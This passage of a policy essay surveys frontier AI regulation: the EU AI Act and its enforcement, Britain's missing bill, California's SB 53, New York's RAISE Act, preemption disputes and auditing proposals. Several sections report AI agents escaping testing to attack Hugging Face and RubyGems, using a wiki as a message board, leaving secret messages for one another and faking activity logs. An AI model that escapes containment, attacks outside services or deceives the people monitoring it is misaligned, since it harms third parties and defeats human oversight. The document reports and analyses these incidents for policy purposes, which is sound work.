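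Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a country with weak safety rules mostly hurts itself. They compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but they didn't race to build unsafe power stations, because an accident would harm the people living nearby. The comparison works for a badly designed medical or driving system, but not for a cyberattack or a pathogen, which can cross borders. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis.

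An American law can also do less when harm comes from abroad. If 60% of the expected harm in the illustration above came from Chinese models beyond the law's reach, even a perfect rule would prevent only 40% of it, and waiting would become the better choice for a rule costing 5. Export controls on chips may slow Chinese developers, but Kapoor and Narayanan consider them far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation, since anyone can download capable open models. An agreement with China could address more of the danger if each side could check that the other was complying. DNA screening and secure software work against models from any country.

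The race argument also leaves out a benefit of going second. Gans notes that governments can learn from harms in other countries that have adopted AI, which gives each government a reason to let another country take the risk. But a government can learn from a foreign accident only if it hears about it, and Chinese and American companies have little reason to publicise their failures unless a law requires them to.

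## 2024 to 2026: binding duties in the European Union, and Britain's wait

The European Union already had a law requiring companies to report such failures. Its AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those duties until a year later.

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models were a late addition, and some governments resisted them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The European Parliament wanted binding duties. The final law has binding duties, set out in a few short articles, and a code that explains how to comply with them.

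### What the Act requires

Article 53 covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm specific to the most capable models.

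Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, which lets it cover a small but very capable model. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify.

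For these models, Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents, and possible remedies, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

The Act does not require a licence, and Article 55 does not define an unacceptable level of risk. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 must comply by August 2027.

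### One risk, from identification to release

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, sets out specific tasks for meeting these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

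Suppose a company is training a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company first describes how the model could cause harm, for example by helping a criminal gang attack power companies. It then studies past attacks, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests must try to bring out the model's full ability, so the company should give the model the tools an attacker would have. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too.

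The company compares the results with risk tiers it has already set in its safety framework. A model might reach one tier if it can break into a well-defended network without human help. The company must leave a margin for error, since its tests may have missed something. If the risk is too high, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse or release the model only to vetted customers. It must then assess the risk again.

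The company may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back or restrict it. It explains its decision, normally before release, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The company still chooses its own tiers, as it does under SB 53, but in the European Union a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it. If the model failed the company's own test and the company released it anyway, the company would have to explain why to the regulator, which can restrict sales.

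The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers signed the Code. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them. Google signed despite warning that the rules could slow AI development in Europe.

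Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

Meta was still bound by the Act after refusing to sign. Under Article 55, a company can use the Code to show that it complies, while one that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. It can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But only following a formal European standard, not signing the Code, would create a legal presumption of compliance.

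So signing mostly makes compliance easier to prove. Meta must still assess its most powerful models for the same kinds of danger, and may end up doing much of the same work as the companies that signed.

### What the Commission can do

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's main powers by article. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced the use of only the first of these powers.

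| Article | Power | Announced use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests since August 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The 3% limit is the higher of the two once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum fine for the largest developers is far above California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before issuing an order under Article 93, it would normally hold talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

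Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought that having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a company more than a single fine.

Employees and contractors can report violations to the Commission anonymously, and Article 89 lets companies that build on a model complain about its developer. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of model developers.

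### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent experts during the year in which developers had duties but it could not enforce them, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. It did not appoint the experts until June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), so there was no panel to give warnings for most of that year.

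Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Detailed rules for evaluating models and imposing fines followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules cover how companies must provide access to a model and how they can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because his firm represents model developers and has seen how the AI Office deals with them.

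Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

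In September the Commission threatened stronger action. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself.

Incident reporting was not working well. OpenAI filed a report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when. It filed no formal report about its agents' attack on RubyGems, a site for sharing software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Euractiv adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. An attack on another organisation's service seems to fit the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, which must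 be reported within five days, but OpenAI could dispute whether this one was serious enough.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). "Investigating" may overstate how far the Commission had gone. In November, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible later (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

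The AI Office had already sent both companies further questions on November 6, which the scientific panel helped write. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, whether Europe was affected and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, which is a good reason to require monitoring as well.

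On November 27, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes this as giving outside evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop will gather advice and not impose a new duty.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

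Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official replied that the Act would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes.

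The official's answer is also hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's statement, reported by Arab48, that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Only a court can settle whether the Act applies before an escape. If it applies only afterwards, the Commission can punish poor containment but cannot easily demand better containment beforehand. The Code partly fills this gap because signatories agree to assess risks during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law to something the Act exempts.

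### Staff

Estimates of the AI Office's staff differ mainly because they count different units. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the whole office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 staff, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027.

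That would bring the two units to about 110. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office probably has fewer people able to test a model than UK AISI does, though it has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks.

### The Omnibus and the objections

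In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but later agreed to delay part of it. The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026.

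The Omnibus left model developers' main duties in Articles 53 and 55 in place. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement of these duties began on schedule.

The American government objects that international rules would hold back innovation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Virkkunen's reply that regulation builds the trust innovation depends on. She may be right about hospitals or banks, which need to trust a product before they buy it, but her reply does not show that the benefit exceeds the cost of compliance.

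Others think the Commission has been too passive. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with silence. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Talking first makes sense when the rules are new and the office is small, but it works less well if companies answer slowly while releasing new models every few months.

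There is little evidence that the duties for general-purpose models have delayed a release. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024, before these duties applied, and its dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training, a matter of privacy law. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10, 2026. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra a week earlier. The clearest sign of an effect is still that companies published fuller safety frameworks before the deadlines.

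### Britain's missing bill

Britain has no comparable law. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked how the country could write laws for a technology it did not yet fully understand. His Conservative government relied on existing regulators and voluntary testing.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on those companies. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a law would make the companies' testing agreements binding and give UK AISI more independence from ministers.

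This plan was modest, since it would mostly have required what several companies were already doing. But the bill did not appear, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Ministers later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, on which AI companies disagree with musicians and writers.

The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The committee can recommend a law but cannot make the government introduce one.

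The committee wanted a much wider law than Labour had promised. A comprehensive bill could protect people from discrimination and surveillance, which a law on testing frontier models would not. But the comprehensive bill would take longer to draft and have more opponents. The government could pass a short law on access to frontier models first and leave the rest for later.

Waiting does Britain less harm than it might, because a company that makes a model safer to satisfy the EU will often sell the same model there. But the AI Act gives British officials no right to see the company's risk report, hear about an incident or order a recall.

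## 2025 to 2026: state disclosure laws and the fight over federal preemption

California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The experts he enlisted at the time of the veto greatly influenced the new law. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025.

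### Why the report preferred disclosure

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They began with the problem that companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. Outsiders knew especially little about where training data came from, how companies secured their models, what tests they ran before release and what effects the models had afterwards. The report recommended making companies share more of this information and giving others ways to check it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

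A company's account of itself needs checking because it may be flattering. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also wanted a system for reporting harm after release, since no safety policy prevents every accident. Some reports might concern problems that existing regulators had the power to fix.

The report also addressed Newsom's request for evidence. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is immature. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted legislators to use simulations, forecasts and the history of other industries, as well as harms that had already happened. They added that early choices about a technology tend to last, as they did with the internet.

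Yoshua Bengio, who had backed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who opposes licensing, reviewed a draft of the report, though this did not mean they endorsed it. The report's eight principles do not specify what a disclosure would have to reveal before the state imposed stricter rules.

### What SB 53 requires

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller AI bill before the legislature. In July 2025 his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding it along the lines of the report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version included annual outside audits, which would start later so that enough auditors could enter the business. The final bill had no audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology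 industry.

Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers as soon as they start training a model above the 10^26 threshold, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million test for large developers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company:

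- uses national and international standards
- sets risk thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them
- chooses safeguards and judges whether they are adequate
- protects unreleased model weights
- responds to critical safety incidents
- manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no particular safety standard, according to a second California State Assembly analysis.

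Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. A small developer's report covers basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

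SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million apply only to large developers, which can be fined for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making a false statement about their compliance, or breaking their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but one with $400 million in revenue could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under SB 53.

Only covered employees can sue under the law, and only over its whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers too.

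### What the public can see

SB 53 sends much of the most useful information to the state, which has to keep most of it confidential.

| Information | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | The text, except for redactions |
| Report on a new model | Everyone | The text, except for redactions |
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary |
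| Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No regular publication |
| Whistleblower's report to the state | Attorney general | An anonymised annual summary |

Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The first summaries of incidents are due by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous description might identify the company, so the first summaries could be vague.

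Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report of how a model broke out of a test could help someone repeat the attack. But in 2026 the public could not tell whether companies had reported any incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Their amendments in early 2026 brought it much closer to California's law.

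| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the companies covered | $100 million spent on training computation | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

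The most important provision cut was the ban on releasing dangerous models. The ban would have let New York challenge a company's judgement about a release, whereas the amended law mainly requires the company to describe that judgement and act on it. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and added an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The main duties begin on January 1, 2027. A company that already complies with SB 53 should be able to reuse most of its framework. New York, like California, does not require the yearly outside audit that Illinois later adopted in SB 315.

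### SB 53's first year

Publishing a framework has been the easiest duty to verify, but it is much harder to tell whether developers follow their frameworks. All five American developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026 had published one, though some had done so before the law required it.

The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project could find no sign of these safeguards. OpenAI read its framework as requiring them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. There is no public sign that the attorney general acted on the complaint.

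The dispute shows how hard it can be to hold a company to a plan it wrote itself. If a sentence in the plan has two reasonable meanings, the company can choose the less demanding one and then rewrite the sentence.

The Hugging Face attack in July was a bigger test. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

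Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the attack may have fallen outside the law. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft, alteration or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
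- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require a kind of actual harm that did not occur at Hugging Face. The fourth also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exclusion probably did not apply, because OpenAI had been testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks, not whether they would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, and thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to prove.

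Later evidence makes the case for a mandatory report stronger than it looked in July. METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, reported on August 26 that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now get round technical controls, which makes it harder to argue that the attack revealed no greater risk. California's official had given his view 16 days before METR published its findings. Even after they came out, though, the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

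New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would leave the same doubt. Arnold and Llerena object that a state often needs a report to find out whether an incident was serious, so it makes little sense to require reports only of incidents already proven serious. They propose that companies report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. To limit the burden, they would let companies send less urgent reports at regular intervals. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to demand details, because existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

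Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because that bill counted a critical failure of a developer's controls, or a model acting without a user's request, as a safety incident. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. The bill's yearly audit might have made more difference. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed to examine just 18 days and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

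In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security. This would be an improvement, but the state would also have to widen its definition of a reportable incident to be sure of learning what the monitoring found.

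*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with a dozen other contributors, calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California must do more to ensure that it learns about serious incidents. The state also needs people who can judge the incident reports. One contributor has since joined the state's emergency office, while Cuéllar went to Anthropic and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, went to OpenAI.

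### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

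The two claims rest on a law against unfair competition, which includes misleading statements, and a law that lets the state act against a public nuisance. Neither was written for AI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though the court might count misleading statements separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than a penalty of that size.

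OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Their disclosures do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, though they may make the lawsuit look unfair. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

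The case suggests that general laws can apply to unsafe testing that SB 53 does not clearly forbid. But they are a slow substitute, since Bonta sued four months after the attack and may need years to win.

### Washington tries to stop the states

While California was writing SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It made an exception for general laws that treated AI like comparable products. The Senate's version pressured states by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money.

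Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas but then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The vote showed that the moratorium text lacked a majority, but the margin overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

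Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories, including Republican states such as Idaho, Louisiana and South Carolina, signed a letter opposing another ban, according to the California Department of Justice. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force could challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally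 regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal rules, or are otherwise illegal.

The order did not cancel any state law. As Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains, Congress displaced state rules on airline prices and car emissions by passing statutes, while the president was relying on lawsuits and pressure from federal agencies. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, and companies had to comply with it.

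In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, which the order could not do. A national standard would replace those laws, with existing agencies in charge rather than a new AI regulator. States would keep some powers, for example to protect children. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and the bills introduced since June differ widely in how much state law they would displace.

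### One national rule or several state ones

When Trump signed the order, he argued that companies would have no hope of building AI if every state had to approve their plans separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone's approval, though his would be a good argument against 50 state licensing laws.

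According to the same article, at least 38 states have laws on AI, but most of these laws cover matters such as deepfakes or chatbots rather than the training of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have copied much of one another's wording. Having several frontier laws therefore probably adds little cost at present for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost could grow if more states passed such laws and each required a different audit, test or deadline.

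There are better reasons to want a federal law. The federal government has national security expertise that OpenAI, in opposing SB 1047, said California lacked. Without a federal law, one large state can in practice set rules for people in the other 49. California also depends heavily on the industry. The L.A. Times reports that AI attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. A governor might hesitate to punish companies that bring in so much money, though Bonta's lawsuit suggests that the money's influence has limits.

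Wiener was concerned with what should happen until Congress acts. He says it is absurd for Washington to pass no rules and also tell the states not to pass any, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Anthropic took a similar view when it endorsed SB 53. It preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but said that AI would keep advancing while Washington reached a consensus, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

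State laws can also help Congress write a better federal law. The Hugging Face attack exposed a flaw in California's definition of an incident, which federal legislators can now avoid. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office may let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The case for preemption would be stronger if Congress had a replacement ready, but the 2025 moratorium would have removed state frontier laws without replacing them.

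### Constitutional challenges

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. Frontier developers sell the same models nationwide, so a state law can affect how a company operates everywhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A challenge to SB 53 on this ground looks weak, because the law imposes the same duties on developers inside and outside California, and publishing a safety plan costs little compared with a training run.

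The First Amendment is a more serious problem for disclosure laws because it limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that its opinion on the chance of a catastrophe is as contestable as a definition of hate speech. California could reply that SB 53 requires the company to disclose what it tests and how it protects its models, and lets it say that the danger is small. The duty to report actual incidents should be the easiest part to defend.

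The Justice Department's first cases have concerned other kinds of AI law. In April 2026 xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring and health care. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports that xAI made both the commerce and the speech arguments, saying that the law could apply to a system affecting a single Coloradan and would force xAI to change its Grok model's output. The Justice Department joined the case and argued instead that the law itself authorised discrimination by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

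Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the constitutionality of SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's law, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of them. These laws may be poor targets for a lawsuit. They require less than Colorado's law did, and OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly supported SB 53, so the government would have trouble presenting it as a serious threat to the industry. A state that required audits or could block a release would probably face a stronger challenge.

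## 2025 to 2026: independent auditors

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly rely on developers to describe their own precautions. An outside auditor could check whether the descriptions are true. In 2026 Illinois required large frontier developers to have yearly audits from 2028, and California passed a law meant to help people tell good auditors from bad ones.

### Regulatory markets

California's law resembles "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety", a 2019 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, while the government checked their results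 and withdrew licences from those that failed.

Using private auditors under public supervision would spare officials from writing detailed technical rules for products that change every few months. Brundage and colleagues prefer this arrangement partly because it would keep any one institution from gaining too much power over AI.

Regulatory markets are easiest to run when failures are common enough to count. A government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by the crash rates of the cars they oversee, but it hopes frontier AI will cause no catastrophes to count. It would therefore have to judge frontier AI regulators by their methods, which would require much of the expertise it had wanted to leave to the market.

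### Who pays the auditor

The main fear is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor will replace any auditor it finds too strict. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard for years before both companies collapsed. Brundage and colleagues cite these cases as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem would be worse in frontier AI, because there are only five to ten American developers to audit, and losing one as a client could ruin a specialised auditing firm.

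Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies could not shop around for easy terms. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. A supervisory body like the one for accountants could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

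In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared pool of money, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise publish criticism of the developer, including how it behaved during the review.

An experiment in another industry suggests that such changes can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their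 pollution. AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the central pool. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two competent auditors may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

### How California's SB 813 changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March its author, Democratic Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. The table's summaries come from CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and its dates from LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

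| Version | Who would verify AI | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private bodies designated by the attorney general | Certification is a defence against liability |
| May 2025 | Private bodies designated by the attorney general | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) designated by a new state commission | No special protection |
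| September 2026, as signed | IVOs designated by an existing state agency | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

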